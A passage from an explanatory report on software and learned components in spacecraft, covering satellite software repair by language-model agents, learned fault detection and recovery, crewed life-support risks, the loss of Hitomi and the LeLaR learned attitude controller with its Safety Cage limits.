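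The old version therefore stays in a separate part of memory. The spacecraft can run the new version on trial and return to the old one if the computer crashes, a monitor detects trouble or ground controllers do not confirm the change by a set time. Rollback restores the software, but it cannot recover fuel the new version wasted or repair a sensor it damaged by pointing it at the Sun. It also has to happen within the time to harm. The rollback code must not depend on anything the update can overwrite, or it will fail as Viking's backup did.

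### SatMend and automated repair from the ground

People spent months preparing Voyager's repair. In *SatMend*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to do comparable work in minutes with agents built on a large language model. The agents stay on the ground, where they read code, use tools and revise their plans as results come in. They repair groups of satellites that run several versions of the same programs and communicate with the ground through one gateway satellite.

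SatMend assigns related versions to the same agent, so the agent can use what it learns about one on the next. The agent examines the source code and the satellite's reports, then decides whether to rewrite code, restart a program or restore its settings. SatMend builds and tests each rewritten version separately. It sends each repair as soon as it passes, while the agent works on the others, and resumes interrupted uploads where they stopped. A separate program on each satellite installs the repair and checks that the application works again.

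Luo and colleagues tested this on the ground, running components of F Prime, NASA's open-source flight software, as programs on a server and simulating the radio contacts. Six set-ups with 16 to 64 satellites contained 224 faulty applications, and each method had ten minutes to repair them. The first contact ended after 90 seconds, and four of the six set-ups had no second contact.

SatMend restored 192 of the 224 faulty applications. The best of four existing AI repair methods, RepairAgent, restored 124, while two sets of fixed recovery rules restored 18 and 36. The fixed rules could only restart programs or restore settings, but 140 of the faults were in the code. In one set-up, SatMend restored 32 applications when repairs were sent early, but only eight when the researchers held back the same repairs until the agents had finished all their work. All of SatMend's failures came in one set-up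 with 64 satellites, where it restored half of the faulty applications.

The 224 applications were copies of a few programs with five kinds of planted fault, so the test was narrower than the total suggests. The researchers also assumed that the program installing the repairs always worked. No repair broke a healthy application, but the regression tests made only 16 checks per target, and a ten-minute limit leaves little time for human review. Such limited checking may be acceptable for file handling, one of the repaired functions, but it would be hard to defend for software that fires thrusters. SatMend repairs C++ code, which an engineer can read afterwards. It does not repair neural network weights, and the kind of inspection Voyager's team relied on would reveal almost nothing about them.

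### Better models after launch

The ability to upload new software is nevertheless one of the better arguments for putting learned components on satellites. Before launch, engineers can train a network only on simulations or data from other spacecraft, but after launch they can retrain it on data from its own sensors. The WorldFloods payload, which maps floods from orbit, has already been updated this way, as Geng and colleagues note. It sent down images, people labelled them, and engineers on the ground retrained the network and uploaded new weights. The Air Force Research Laboratory has likewise uploaded a learned controller to a satellite in orbit. An operator can launch with conventional software and add a network once there is evidence to support using it.

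The improvement depends on getting the right data back, which a faulty network can prevent. If an image filter wrongly discards pictures of floods, operators never receive the pictures that would expose the error and help correct it. Geng and colleagues propose that the satellite also keep some images chosen without the network. In their simulated disaster, where the satellite could transmit only a tenth of the data, their full system delivered 14.3% more of the important images than a simpler rule-based one.

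Updates are most useful where a mission can wait for them. A poor image filter loses some pictures each day until it is replaced. A lander has only one attempt at landing, so updating its landing network after a crash cannot help. A network that controls attitude can be replaced in flight, but only if the current version or a conventional backup keeps the satellite powered and in radio contact until the new one arrives.

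## Fault detection and recovery, including life support

A spacecraft that is waiting for new software, or for its next contact with Earth, relies on fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) to survive. Conventional FDIR follows fixed rules. Researchers are testing learned components that might detect faults the rules miss, though most tests so far have been on the ground. FDIR is harder on a crewed spacecraft because people need air, pressure and cooling throughout the recovery.

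### A conventional recovery, step by step

Suppose a satellite has four reaction wheels and needs three to control its attitude. The flight computer reads each wheel's speed once a second and compares it with the commanded speed. Engineers have set a limit of 50 revolutions per minute on the difference. A bearing begins to stick, one wheel slows, and the difference passes the limit.

The computer does not respond to a bad reading at once, because electrical noise or a corrupted message can also cause one. A draft of the ECSS standard for uncrewed spacecraft (ECSS, 2024), later published as *Space segment operability* (2025), bars FDIR from triggering on a single sample. Designers can have the computer wait for several bad samples in a row or compare readings from separate sensors.

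If the computer samples every Δt seconds and waits for n bad samples, confirmation takes up to n × Δt seconds from the start of the fault. Here, five samples take up to five seconds. A larger n prevents more false triggers but leaves less time to isolate the fault and recover before harm occurs.

The computer then looks up what to do. According to ESA's flight procedure for the Herschel space telescope, each entry in a monitoring list specified a measurement, a check on it, and the event report to produce if the check failed. A separate service could link that event to an automatic action. Controllers could add or change up to 13 measurements with one command, which let them adjust the monitoring without rewriting the flight software.

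The software isolates the fault by comparing related measurements. If a second sensor shows the wheel turning at the right speed, the first sensor is probably wrong. If both show a slow wheel and the motor is drawing a lot of current, friction is the more likely cause. A slow wheel with no current suggests failed electronics.

Designers usually arrange recovery in levels. If a reaction wheel develops a fault, for example, its own electronics may restart first. If that fails, the flight software switches the wheel off and uses the spare. If the flight software itself stops working, separate hardware can restart the computer or switch to a backup and put the spacecraft in safe mode. Ground controllers handle any remaining problems. Each level has to wait long enough for the one below it to finish, or two levels may respond to the same fault at once.

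The ECSS draft also requires every automatic reconfiguration to have a predictable maximum duration and to end in a known state that is observable from the ground. FDIR keeps running in safe mode. For deep-space missions, the draft recommends that a spacecraft be able to survive in safe mode for at least the longest solar conjunction plus ten days, which would be about a month at Mars.

### What fixed limits miss

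A wheel motor might draw 0.1 amperes at a steady speed and 0.4 while it accelerates the wheel, so engineers set the alarm at 0.5. If bearing wear adds 0.01 amperes a month, the current during acceleration takes ten months to reach the alarm limit, and by then the steady current has doubled to 0.2 amperes.

A fixed limit can also miss an abnormal combination of values that are each normal on their own. A current of 0.4 amperes is normal while a wheel is accelerating, but a wheel that draws 0.4 amperes at a steady speed probably has a problem. *Hera AI FDIR* (Voldrich, Luschykov and colleagues, 2025) gives this weakness as a reason to use machine learning.

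Engineers could write a separate, well-chosen limit for steady speeds that would catch both faults. But 16 measurements form 120 pairs, and the normal relationship within a pair can change with temperature or operating mode. *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (2018) describes the usual remedy, in which people on the ground study plots and statistics as well as alarms. They can spot a slow drift this way, but only in the telemetry they receive and have time to examine.

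### How an autoencoder detects a fault

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Its first half, the encoder, turns a stretch of telemetry into an internal code, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the telemetry from that code. Engineers train it on normal data so that it rebuilds normal behaviour well and, they hope, anything else badly.

The software compares each measurement xᵢ with its reconstruction x̂ᵢ and adds up the squared differences:

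E = Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error, E, exceeds a threshold. For example, if a wheel draws high current while turning steadily, a network that has learned to associate high current with acceleration will tend to reconstruct the current too low. The error is then large even though every individual value is within its limits.

This method can be trained without examples of failures, which suits spacecraft because failures are rare. Harwot (2023) notes in *AI FDIR* that recordings usually contain no failures and that each spacecraft's data are specific to it.

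The main weakness is that unusual behaviour may be healthy, so a rare but legitimate command can look like a fault. The network can also miss a fault if the "normal" training data contain early signs of it that nobody noticed, because it may learn to reproduce those signs.

### Reaction wheels and peepholes

*On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa et al., 2026) tested an autoencoder on recordings from an ESA Earth-observation mission. Each of the four reaction wheels supplied four measurements, such as motor performance, rotation and temperature. The network examined 16 consecutive samples of all 16 measurements at a time, or 256 numbers. It has about two million weights and was trained on 850,000 normal examples. Its internal code also has 256 numbers, so the code's size alone does not force the network to compress its input.

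The researchers made artificial faults by corrupting normal data with random noise, a constant offset, a spike, a sudden step or a change in the signal's frequency content. They scored the detector by AUC, the probability that a faulty example gets a higher error than a normal one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. The AUC was 1 for all five kinds of fault when the faults affected every measurement, and 0.97 for one kind when the faults affected only one wheel.

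These faults were fairly easy to see because each disturbance was about as strong as the signal. None was a slow drift, although Capelli and colleagues cite slow degradation as a reason to go beyond fixed limits. A bearing that had just begun to wear would probably disturb the signal much less.

An alarm from an autoencoder gives operators a single number and no explanation. Capelli and colleagues add one with "peepholes", which they calculate from activity inside the network in three steps:

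1. They analyse the weights of the layer that produces the internal code and find the 50 combinations of its inputs that affect its output most. This reduces the layer's activity to 50 numbers.
2. They sort past examples of these 50-number summaries into 50 clusters. For a new example, they calculate a list d of the probabilities that it belongs to each cluster.
3. They use examples with known faults to build a table U, which gives the share of each kind of fault within each cluster. The peephole is p = Ud, a list of probabilities for the possible faults.

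Suppose a new example has an 80% chance of belonging to a cluster in which 90% of the known faults were offsets, and a 20% chance of belonging to one in which 10% were. The peephole's value for "offset" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. An engineer can follow this calculation but can't tell from it why the network's internal activity differed between the two clusters.

When a fault affected all the measurements, peepholes mostly identified its kind, but they confused altered frequency content with noise and steps. They were worse at finding the faulty wheel. They located noise and spikes well, but for the other three kinds of fault they were strongly biased towards the first wheel. The researchers reasonably see this as a way to expose a bias in the network, but the output is not yet a safe basis for choosing which wheel to switch off. In the one real anomaly they examined, the peepholes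 suggested an offset or step, which matched the telemetry.

Capelli and colleagues call the extra computing load marginal but give no running time or memory use on a flight processor. At four bytes per weight, the autoencoder itself would take up about eight megabytes. They tested it on recorded data, and it had no way to start a recovery.

### Hera, Columbus and a satellite constellation

The software company Huld has come closer to fitting a detector onto a flight computer. It developed one for Hera, an ESA spacecraft launched in October 2024 to study the asteroid that NASA's DART probe had struck. The detector was designed to run on a LEON 3, a radiation-tolerant processor. Because Hera had not flown yet, the first version was trained on data from Mars Express, an older ESA orbiter. Harwot reports that it ran on one processor core without an operating system, took 75 milliseconds per decision,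 and needed 20 kilobytes of working memory and 750 kilobytes of read-only memory.

Voldrich and colleagues then trained new models on data from Hera's first four months of flight. They used the current, torque and speed for each of its four wheels and left out temperature, which depends on outside conditions and was partly missing. Each input covers about six hours, with samples almost 11 minutes apart. This sampling suits slow degradation, but the detector could easily miss a fault that causes damage in seconds.

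The older type of detector, which has to be trained on artificial faults, still performed best. The team moved to a simpler one that learns where normal data lie and flags data far outside that region, partly because its decisions should be easier to explain. Its main block of working memory is only 15.78 kilobytes.

Hera's data contained no real anomalies, so the team added artificial trends and noise. Noise in a single measurement was the hardest to detect. Legitimate commands caused false alarms, which the team tried to reduce by giving the network more of the normal examples it had flagged as suspicious. The team also tried a cautious rule, which raised an alarm if any one of several indicators suggested a fault, and a "reckless" rule, which required two. The cautious rule caught more faults but gave more false alarms. In October 2025 the team still listed running the detector on Hera's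 second processor core as future work.

ORBIT-STAR, an Airbus project for ESA, added an autoencoder for people to use alongside the existing fault monitoring of Columbus, the European laboratory on the International Space Station. The data covered five measurements over more than ten years and included 25 anomalies and rare events. ESA's *ORBIT-STAR* (2024) reports a ground test with the Columbus software and the kind of laptop the crew uses. The autoencoder found everything the standard FDIR found, as well as larger drifts and disagreements between sensors that that system could not recognise.

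However, the network had trouble with paired sensors. It could miss a sensor stuck at a constant value if its partner's reading was similar. When two sensors disagreed, it often flagged both as faulty. For example, if a working sensor reads 20 degrees and its faulty partner reads 26, the network may rebuild both readings as 23 because it has learned that the two normally agree. Each reading is then three degrees from its rebuilt value, so operators cannot tell from the errors which sensor has failed.

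A second program searched old anomaly reports and command logs for similar cases. It worked only after the team labeled these records, because the original writers had not always noted which measurements a fault affected or why controllers sent a command.

Airbus has also tested a fault-detection system, ADAP, on real faults from four satellites with 20 years of telemetry. In *Anomalies Detection And Prognosis*, Ales (2023) reports that ADAP detected a heating fault and an attitude-sensor fault well before conventional FDIR, as well as power losses that conventional FDIR could not detect. The early signs of the heating and sensor faults were in data that operators had marked as normal. The attitude-sensor model performed worse when the team moved it to another satellite in the same constellation, so even closely related spacecraft may need separate training and testing.

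| Detector | Evidence | Did it fly? | Could it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel autoencoder of Capelli and colleagues | Real recordings with artificial faults, plus one real anomaly | No | No, it gave an alarm and an explanation |
| Hera detector | Real recordings with artificial faults, and trials on a LEON 3 | Not by October 2025 | No, it gave an alarm |
| ORBIT-STAR | Real Columbus data, replayed on the ground | No | It alerted crew and ground; the platform could also have carried commands |
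| ADAP | Real faults, on flight-like hardware | Not in the work reported in 2023 | Its design included logic for starting a recovery, which Airbus demonstrated on the ground |

### Why a low false-alarm rate can still be too high

A detector that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day. If it gives a false alarm on 0.01% of normal inputs, operators get about nine a day. Capelli and colleagues set their threshold to keep the false alarm rate below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 86 a day at one decision a second.

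If the satellite has one real fault a year, nine false alarms a day add up to more than 3,000 for each real fault. The operators would soon have good reason to ignore the detector. *Machine Learning for Reliability Engineering and Safety Applications* (2020) warns that even a small false-alarm rate can overwhelm the people whose workload a detector was supposed to reduce.

Requiring two alarms in a row as confirmation filters out fewer false alarms than it would if they were independent, because successive inputs overlap. A detector that looks at the last 16 samples and moves forward by one reuses 15 of them in its next decision, so one odd but harmless pattern can set off a run of alarms. Independent false alarms would occur twice in a row about once in three years, but engineers have to measure how often runs occur in normal data.

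Results on real anomalies give a better idea of the difficulty than results on artificial ones. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, tested a detector on ESA records from two missions in strict order of time. It needed no labelled faults and retrained every month. It scored about 0.70 on both missions by F0.5, a measure that combines precision P, the share of alarms that are real, with recall R, the share of anomalies that the detector finds:

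F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

The formula gives precision more weight than recall. For example, a detector would score 0.70 if 80% of its alarms were real and it found 47% of the anomalies. This score is not directly comparable with an AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, but it is far below the near-perfect results on artificial faults. Monthly retraining also carries a risk, because the network may learn to treat a slow drift as normal.

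### Detecting, diagnosing and acting

Operators can tolerate many mistakes from a learned fault detector that only sends alarms to the ground. A false alarm wastes some of their attention. A missed fault leaves the spacecraft no worse off than it would be without the detector, as long as the conventional monitors keep working and operators don't loosen those monitors' limits because they trust the detector.

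Diagnosis needs more trust because recovery depends on it. Suppose the fourth wheel on the four-wheel satellite is sticking, but a biased detector identifies the first as faulty. The computer switches off the first wheel, which leaves the satellite with only the three wheels it needs, one of them faulty.

Acting on a detected fault needs the most trust. If each of the nine daily alarms put the satellite into safe mode, and operators on the ground took a day to bring it back, the satellite would do almost no work. Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a harmful action. Starfish Space lost its Otter 24C satellite because the fault protection switched off the radio transmitter.

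A project can limit these risks by letting the network start only harmless actions, such as recording more telemetry or alerting the ground. Fixed rules, which engineers can test separately, would still determine whether to switch off equipment. This response is slower, but the slow faults that learned detectors are best suited to finding usually leave time for a second check. The ECSS draft requires the ground to be able to switch each automatic function on or off separately, so operators could stop a learned detector from triggering actions while keeping the rest of FDIR working.

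European guidance has not yet settled how far to use AI for fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR). *SAVOIR FDIR Handbook update* (Fontana, Girouart and colleagues, 2023) listed AI-based FDIR as an open topic for a handbook that European spacecraft designers use.

### Air, pressure, fire and temperature

An uncrewed satellite in safe mode can switch off most of its equipment and wait, but a crewed spacecraft must keep its air supply running. The crew may have a refuge, such as another module or a docked capsule, but that also needs working life support.

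How quickly a failure harms the crew depends on which function fails and the size of the cabin. A person breathes out roughly a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day. If the equipment that removes it fails in a capsule with four people and 20 cubic metres of air, the concentration rises by one percentage point about every two hours. After 11 hours it reaches 5%, enough to cause headaches and breathlessness. In a station with seven people and 900 cubic metres of air, a rise of one percentage point takes more than two days.

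A leak can be much faster. At room temperature, the pressure in a cabin of volume V with a clean hole of area A falls roughly as

P(t) = P₀e^(−t/τ), where τ = V / (200A)

with V in cubic metres, A in square metres and τ in seconds. Through a hole one centimetre across, the capsule loses half its air in 15 minutes, which leaves the pressure about as low as at an altitude of 5,500 metres. The station takes about 11 hours. A crew near the Moon could not wait for the ground in the first case, given the response time of more than an hour worked out earlier, but could in the second.

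Cabin pressure can fall without a leak. If a sealed cabin cools from 20 to 11 degrees Celsius, its pressure drops by 3%. Software can distinguish cooling from a leak by checking pressure and temperature together. This check relies on a known law of physics and needs no learned component.

Fire is an example of how one recovery can interfere with another. In weightlessness, hot air does not rise, so a fire depends largely on ventilation for fresh oxygen. Switching off the fans slows the fire and the spread of smoke. But the fans also cool equipment and carry away exhaled carbon dioxide, which can otherwise collect around a sleeping astronaut's head. An automatic response to a false smoke alarm can therefore create a hazard if it keeps the fans off too long.

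Temperature faults often leave more time for diagnosis. In *Towards Explainable Anomaly Detection in Safety-critical Systems*, Iino, Nomoto and colleagues applied an explainable detector to telemetry from the thermal control system of the space station's Japanese module. A learned model predicts normal behaviour, and a difference between the prediction and the telemetry suggests an anomaly. To trace an abnormal temperature to the function that caused it, they combined the model with a map of how the system's functions depend on one another and a formal language for stating requirements.

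Peepholes explain an alarm using the network's internal activity, whereas this approach uses the engineers' description of the system. A flight controller may find its explanations easier to check, but they will omit any dependency missing from that description. Iino and colleagues intend the detector to help flight controllers and specialists, who would still choose the remedy.

### Crew override and its limits

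NASA's technical requirements for human-rated spacecraft (2023) require a crewed spacecraft to withstand at least one failure without a catastrophe, except for some hazards that designers must control in other ways. Fire extinguishers, breathing masks and pressure suits for launch and entry do not count towards this requirement, because they limit the harm after the initial safeguards have failed. The document is not fully consistent, since it elsewhere gives pressure suits worn during re-entry as an example of a backup for cabin pressure.

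The requirements also favour backups of a different design where an unexpected condition could cause two identical systems to fail. NASA accepts that developers can rarely prove complex software free of hazardous behaviour, so it requires a way to limit the harm if critical software misbehaves. This requirement would apply to a neural network in a critical function as much as to conventional code.

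The crew must be able to override high-level automation, including automatic aborts and changes of mode, unless switching to manual control would cause a catastrophe. They must also be able to steer the spacecraft by hand, except during parts of the flight where manual control is impossible or useless. Choosing among options offered by the automatic guidance doesn't count as steering by hand. A similar test would be useful for AI in life support, because a crew that can only choose among a network's suggestions cannot overcome an error that affects every suggestion.

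The software must be trustworthy even when the crew can override it. NASA requires functions essential to survival to work without help from Earth, and *HR-39*, the agency's handbook page on this rule, adds that the system must also be able to make itself safe if the crew is absent or incapacitated. A slow leak or a build-up of carbon dioxide may impair the crew's thinking just when they most need to overrule a mistake. Because the same software has to follow a capable crew's commands and protect an unconscious crew, judging which situation applies is itself safety-critical.

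### Medical decisions far from Earth

NASA lists medical evacuation and treatment for decompression sickness among the basic needs of human-rated missions. On the space station, a sick astronaut can talk to a doctor on the ground almost immediately, and the crew can return to Earth if necessary. Near Mars, messages can take 44 minutes to travel to Earth and back, and a return to Earth takes months.

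Medical decision support software uses symptoms, measurements and medical records to suggest a diagnosis or treatment. In 2025 Google and NASA described a proof of concept, the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, for missions where replies from Earth are delayed. Such a tool is most useful for illnesses that develop over minutes or hours, when the crew has time to consult it but may not have time to wait for Earth. It is less useful for a persistent rash, which can wait for a reply. Severe bleeding leaves no time for a long consultation, so the crew must rely on training and checklists.

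The evidence for medical software comes mainly from patients on Earth. Weightlessness shifts fluid towards the head and changes the heart, bones and muscles, so a measurement that is normal on Earth may not be normal in space. Fewer than a thousand people have been to space, which is too few to provide many examples of most illnesses.

The crew member with medical training can reject a bad suggestion only if they recognise it, and they may be the patient. A tool that shows the symptoms behind its advice, lists dangerous alternatives and gives the next test is easier to check than one that only names a treatment. Ground staff can review the advice later, which helps with a course of antibiotics but not with an injection already given.

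### Answers to the four questions

| Function | Worst failure | Time to harm | Can people step in? | Independent backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned alarm added to conventional FDIR | A missed fault or wasted attention | Depends on the fault | Usually | The conventional monitors |
| Automatic recovery on an uncrewed spacecraft | Loss of the mission | Seconds to days | Only for slow faults, and if the radio still works | Spare hardware and safe mode, unless the recovery disables them |
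| Cabin pressure | Death of the crew | Minutes to hours | The crew can if alert; the ground often cannot | Closed hatches, reserve gas or another module |
| Carbon dioxide removal | Death of the crew | Hours to days | Usually, if the alarm works | A second removal system |
| Fire response | Death of the crew | Minutes | The crew can; the ground often cannot | Extinguishers and masks, which NASA does not count as failure tolerance |
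| Medical advice | Death of the patient | Minutes to weeks | Yes, if someone on board can judge the advice | Checklists and delayed help from doctors |

Systems that handle cabin pressure loss and fire need the most trust, but learned components currently add the least there because the useful responses are few and engineers can write them down in advance. A rule that monitors how fast the pressure is falling can detect a leak in the capsule within seconds, and testers can check the rule with a valve and a vacuum chamber. Learned detectors are more useful for worn bearings, drifting sensors and failing cooling loops, where there is often time for a person or a simpler program to check the alarm before anything acts on it.

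## Attitude control

Even a satellite without a crew has to point the right way. Universidad Politécnica de Madrid's *Can Artificial Intelligence steer a satellite?* (2025), which describes a study of learned control for small satellites, calls attitude control one of the most safety-critical tasks in space. A controller that commands a fast spin can break a spacecraft apart in minutes, while a small pointing error usually takes hours to cause harm.

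### Why a spacecraft has to point the right way

A flat solar panel produces full power when it faces the Sun, half when it is turned 60 degrees away, and none at 90 degrees or more, which leaves the spacecraft with only its battery. Attitude also affects temperature, because designers choose which sides will take sunlight and which will radiate heat into space. If the spacecraft turns around, its radiators absorb sunlight while equipment on the shaded side may freeze. A pointing error can also make a narrow antenna beam miss Earth, or let direct sunlight damage the detectors in telescopes and other optical instruments.

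Some spacecraft tolerate a wrong attitude better than others. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes InnoCube, a small German satellite that has solar panels on all its long sides and gains power even while tumbling. Hitomi, a Japanese observatory, needed its panels to face the Sun and lost power when it turned away.

### One control cycle, from sensors to wheels

An attitude control system repeats the same steps many times an hour. On InnoCube it repeats them once a second.

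The cycle starts with the sensors. Gyroscopes measure how fast the spacecraft is rotating. A star tracker photographs the sky and works out the attitude from the positions of the stars. Sun sensors measure the direction of the Sun, and a magnetometer measures Earth's magnetic field.

The computer then estimates the attitude. Between star-tracker readings, it adds up the rotation that the gyroscopes measure. For a turn about one axis:

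new angle = old angle + (ω − b) × Δt

Here ω is the measured rotation rate, Δt is the time since the last step, and b is the gyroscope's bias, the false rotation it reports when it is still. If b is wrong by only 0.01 degrees per second, the estimate drifts by 36 degrees in an hour. Star trackers do not drift this way, but they give readings less often and stop working when Earth blocks their view. A Kalman filter combines the two sensors by comparing each star-tracker reading with the predicted attitude and correcting both the attitude and the bias by a fraction of the difference. A larger fraction, or gain, corrects errors sooner but lets more measurement noise into the estimate.

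Next, the computer compares the estimate with the target and calculates a turning force, or torque. InnoCube's conventional controller is a proportional-derivative (PD) controller. For a turn about one axis, its formula is approximately

τ = −kₚ sin(e/2) − k_d ω

where τ is the torque, e is the pointing error, ω is now the bias-corrected rotation rate, and kₚ and k_d are fixed numbers. The first term pushes the satellite towards the target, and the second slows it down so that it does not swing past. If InnoCube is at rest 10 degrees from its target, the formula gives about 0.35 millinewton-metres, roughly a sixth of what one wheel can deliver. If the satellite is already turning towards the target at one degree per second, the second term cancels about three-quarters of that.

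Reaction wheels produce torque by changing speed. Sunlight, thin air and Earth's magnetic field push on the satellite, so the wheels must spin faster and faster to hold it steady, until they reach their maximum speed. Magnetic coils, also called magnetorquers, prevent this by pushing against Earth's field while the wheels slow down. The coils are so weak that a single wheel command can cancel hundreds of coil commands. The coils also work only if the computer knows the satellite's orientation in the field.

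### How Japan lost Hitomi

Conventional automation can fail at several points in this cycle at once. The Japanese space agency, JAXA, launched Hitomi, a 2.7-tonne X-ray observatory, on 17 February 2016 and lost it 38 days later. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs what happened from telemetry and simulations. Times below are in Japan Standard Time.

At about 03:22 on 26 March, Hitomi finished turning from the Crab Nebula towards a distant galaxy. Earth was blocking its star tracker, so the computer relied on gyroscopes. At about 04:10 the star tracker began working again and the computer reset its Kalman filter. Engineers had chosen a high gain for this reset so that astronomers could start observing sooner. They knew the bias estimate would jump, but on earlier turns further star-tracker readings had quickly brought it back down.

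This time the star tracker dropped out almost at once, and the bias estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees per hour. JAXA attributed the dropout to too few bright stars meeting a detection threshold, which the team had not yet adjusted in orbit. The computer calculated that the motionless satellite was rotating and used the wheels to counter this, which set Hitomi turning at about 22 degrees per hour.

The star tracker was back by about 04:14, and its readings were correct. But to protect against noise, the computer rejected any reading that differed from its own estimate by more than one degree. At 21.7 degrees per hour, the error in that estimate passed one degree in less than three minutes, so the computer kept rejecting the correct readings.

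Fault protection should have detected that the solar panels were turning away from the Sun, but it calculated the Sun's direction from the same wrong attitude estimate. Hitomi had a separate sun sensor, but the project had left it out of this check because its accurate range was 20 degrees, and normal observations allowed the Sun to be up to 30 degrees off. Using it might have caused unnecessary safe modes. Engineers had also discussed an automatic alarm for missing star-tracker updates but left the monitoring to controllers on the ground.

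Ground controllers had three contacts with Hitomi during the drift, at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52, each lasting about 12 minutes. Telemetry showed an abnormal attitude, low power in daylight and unexpected temperatures. JAXA found that the project had not adequately communicated the procedure for monitoring the count of missed star-tracker updates. By the last contact, the Sun was 123 degrees from the side that should have faced it. The wheels were also close to their limit, because the coils could not unload them while the computer's attitude estimate was wrong.

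Soon after that contact ended at 10:04, the wheels reached the limit and the computer switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. This mode could have saved Hitomi because it switched to backup equipment and searched for the Sun with a sun sensor, but the thruster settings were wrong. Controllers had replaced them on 28 February, after Hitomi extended a long boom that changed how its mass was distributed. Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite* attributes the problem to settings that did not properly account for the boom. According to JAXA's report, an operator at a support company copied numbers from one software tool into another without changing the negative ones to positive, a step that no manual mentioned. Another operator was supposed to check the result in a simulator, but a spoken instruction did not make the need clear, and nobody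 ran the check.

With these settings, a request for negative torque made the thrusters produce positive torque, so each attempt to slow the spin made it faster. JAXA estimates that Hitomi broke up at 10:37, about half an hour after the thrusters took over. The boom and solar panels would have broken at 90 to 150 degrees per second, depending on the part and the axis. These rates are more than 10,000 times that of the original drift. There was no signal when the next contact began at 16:40.

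Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* blames the loss on "short-cuts and human error". That describes the thruster settings well but explains less about the drift, when the software followed rules engineers had deliberately chosen. Each rule saved observing time or avoided a false alarm, but together they left the computer with no independent check on its estimate. JAXA found that the project had set detailed requirements for good observations but few for safety.

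### LeLaR, a learned controller on InnoCube

On Hitomi, the step from estimate to torque worked, since the controller responded sensibly to the attitude it was given. LeLaR, a project at the University of Würzburg, used a neural network for this step on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that went into orbit in January 2025. Conventional software still estimated the satellite's attitude, and the network turned that estimate into commands for the three wheels.

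One argument for a learned controller is that the fixed numbers in a PD formula suit only one set of conditions. *Intelligent Control of Spacecraft Reaction Wheel Attitude Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (El-Dalahmeh, Jabbarpour and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network controlled a satellite with a faulty wheel better than a PD controller did, though only in simulation. LeLaR aimed to find out whether a network trained only in simulation would work on a real satellite, and it did not test a failed wheel.

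Djebko and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning. Its reward was highest when the satellite came within about one degree of the target, smaller while it was approaching, and negative when it moved away. To prepare the network for differences between the simulation and the real satellite, they varied the simulated satellite's moment of inertia (its resistance to being turned) by up to 15% about each axis. They also added sensor noise, which they had recorded from a copy of the satellite's hardware in a vacuum chamber and then increased by 20%.

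The network receives 39 numbers each second. Most are pairs of successive readings, so that the network can respond to how the satellite is changing:

- The pointing error takes eight numbers, since each orientation needs four.
- The rotation error, wheel speeds, wheel-speed errors and magnetic field take six each.
- The previous wheel command takes three.
- Four more combine or summarise the latest wheel speeds and magnetic field.

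The network has three hidden layers of 64 nodes and takes 38 milliseconds to calculate a command on InnoCube's small processor, well within the one-second cycle.

The first flight test took place on 30 October 2025, during a pass over the ground station. The satellite started about 149 degrees from its target and was already rotating. It settled in 114 seconds, meaning the error about each axis fell below one degree and stayed there for at least 15 seconds. Over the next 276 seconds, the average error about the three axes was 0.20, 0.44 and 0.00 degrees, and the error never exceeded 0.66 degrees. The network had much less torque available than in training, because the operators had limited it to about 15% of the wheels' maximum. Djebko and colleagues describe the test as the first time an AI-based controller had oriented a spacecraft in orbit. A US CubeSat flew another learned controller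 in 2026.

### Comparing the network with the conventional controller

The team then retrained the network with the new limits for a billion simulated steps, or about 32 years of flight. In December 2025 they tested the new version and InnoCube's PD controller on the same two lists of turns. One list repeated a 120-degree turn, and the other used several different turns. In both, the first turn started from whatever attitude the satellite had at the time.

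| Test | Neural network | PD controller |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated turn, seven manoeuvres | All seven settled within 1 degree, in 44 to 96 seconds | Three settled within 1 degree, in 66 to 74 seconds; all seven settled within 1.8 degrees |
| Different turns, six manoeuvres | All six settled within 1 degree, in 52 to 124 seconds | Two settled within 1 degree, in 78 and 134 seconds; all six settled within 2 degrees |

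The network was more accurate, but the tests did not compare the best versions of each method. InnoCube's most demanding original task needed an accuracy of only 17 degrees, so its engineers had no reason to tune the PD controller for one degree, and the team did not retune it for the tests. Djebko and colleagues therefore present it as a reference, not a direct competitor. El-Dalahmeh and colleagues list lasting small errors as a known weakness of PD controllers. A conventional remedy is to add a term that grows while the error lasts, and a tuned controller of that kind might have closed much of the gap. The PD controller also gave smoother commands than the network.

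The simulation predicted the network's final accuracy better than its speed. Excluding the first manoeuvre, the repeated turns averaged 69 seconds in orbit and 37 seconds in simulation.

### The Safety Cage

The team added a Safety Cage, which consists of limits on wheel speed and torque and a monitor that runs alongside the controller. The monitor compares telemetry with rules that operators can change from the ground, and it shuts off the network if the satellite breaks a rule. The wheels and coils then receive no more commands, and after a set time the wheels lose power. Only an operator can start a new experiment.

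Operators limited InnoCube's rotation rate to 20 degrees per second about any axis. A faster spin could strain the flexible antennas, disrupt communication and reduce solar power. Starting from rest, a wheel at full torque would bring the spacecraft to this limit about its long axis in less than two seconds, and to about 170 degrees per second in 15 seconds. With the torque cap that the team used in the later tests, reaching the limit would take about six seconds.

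The cap on wheel speed limits how fast the satellite can spin, however long the network gives bad commands. The original cap for the long axis was 500 revolutions per minute, which could turn a satellite starting at rest at about 17 degrees per second. Operators later raised the cap to 700, which could turn it at about 24 degrees per second. The cap alone could then no longer guarantee that the satellite stayed within its spin limit, so the monitor had to be ready to stop the network.

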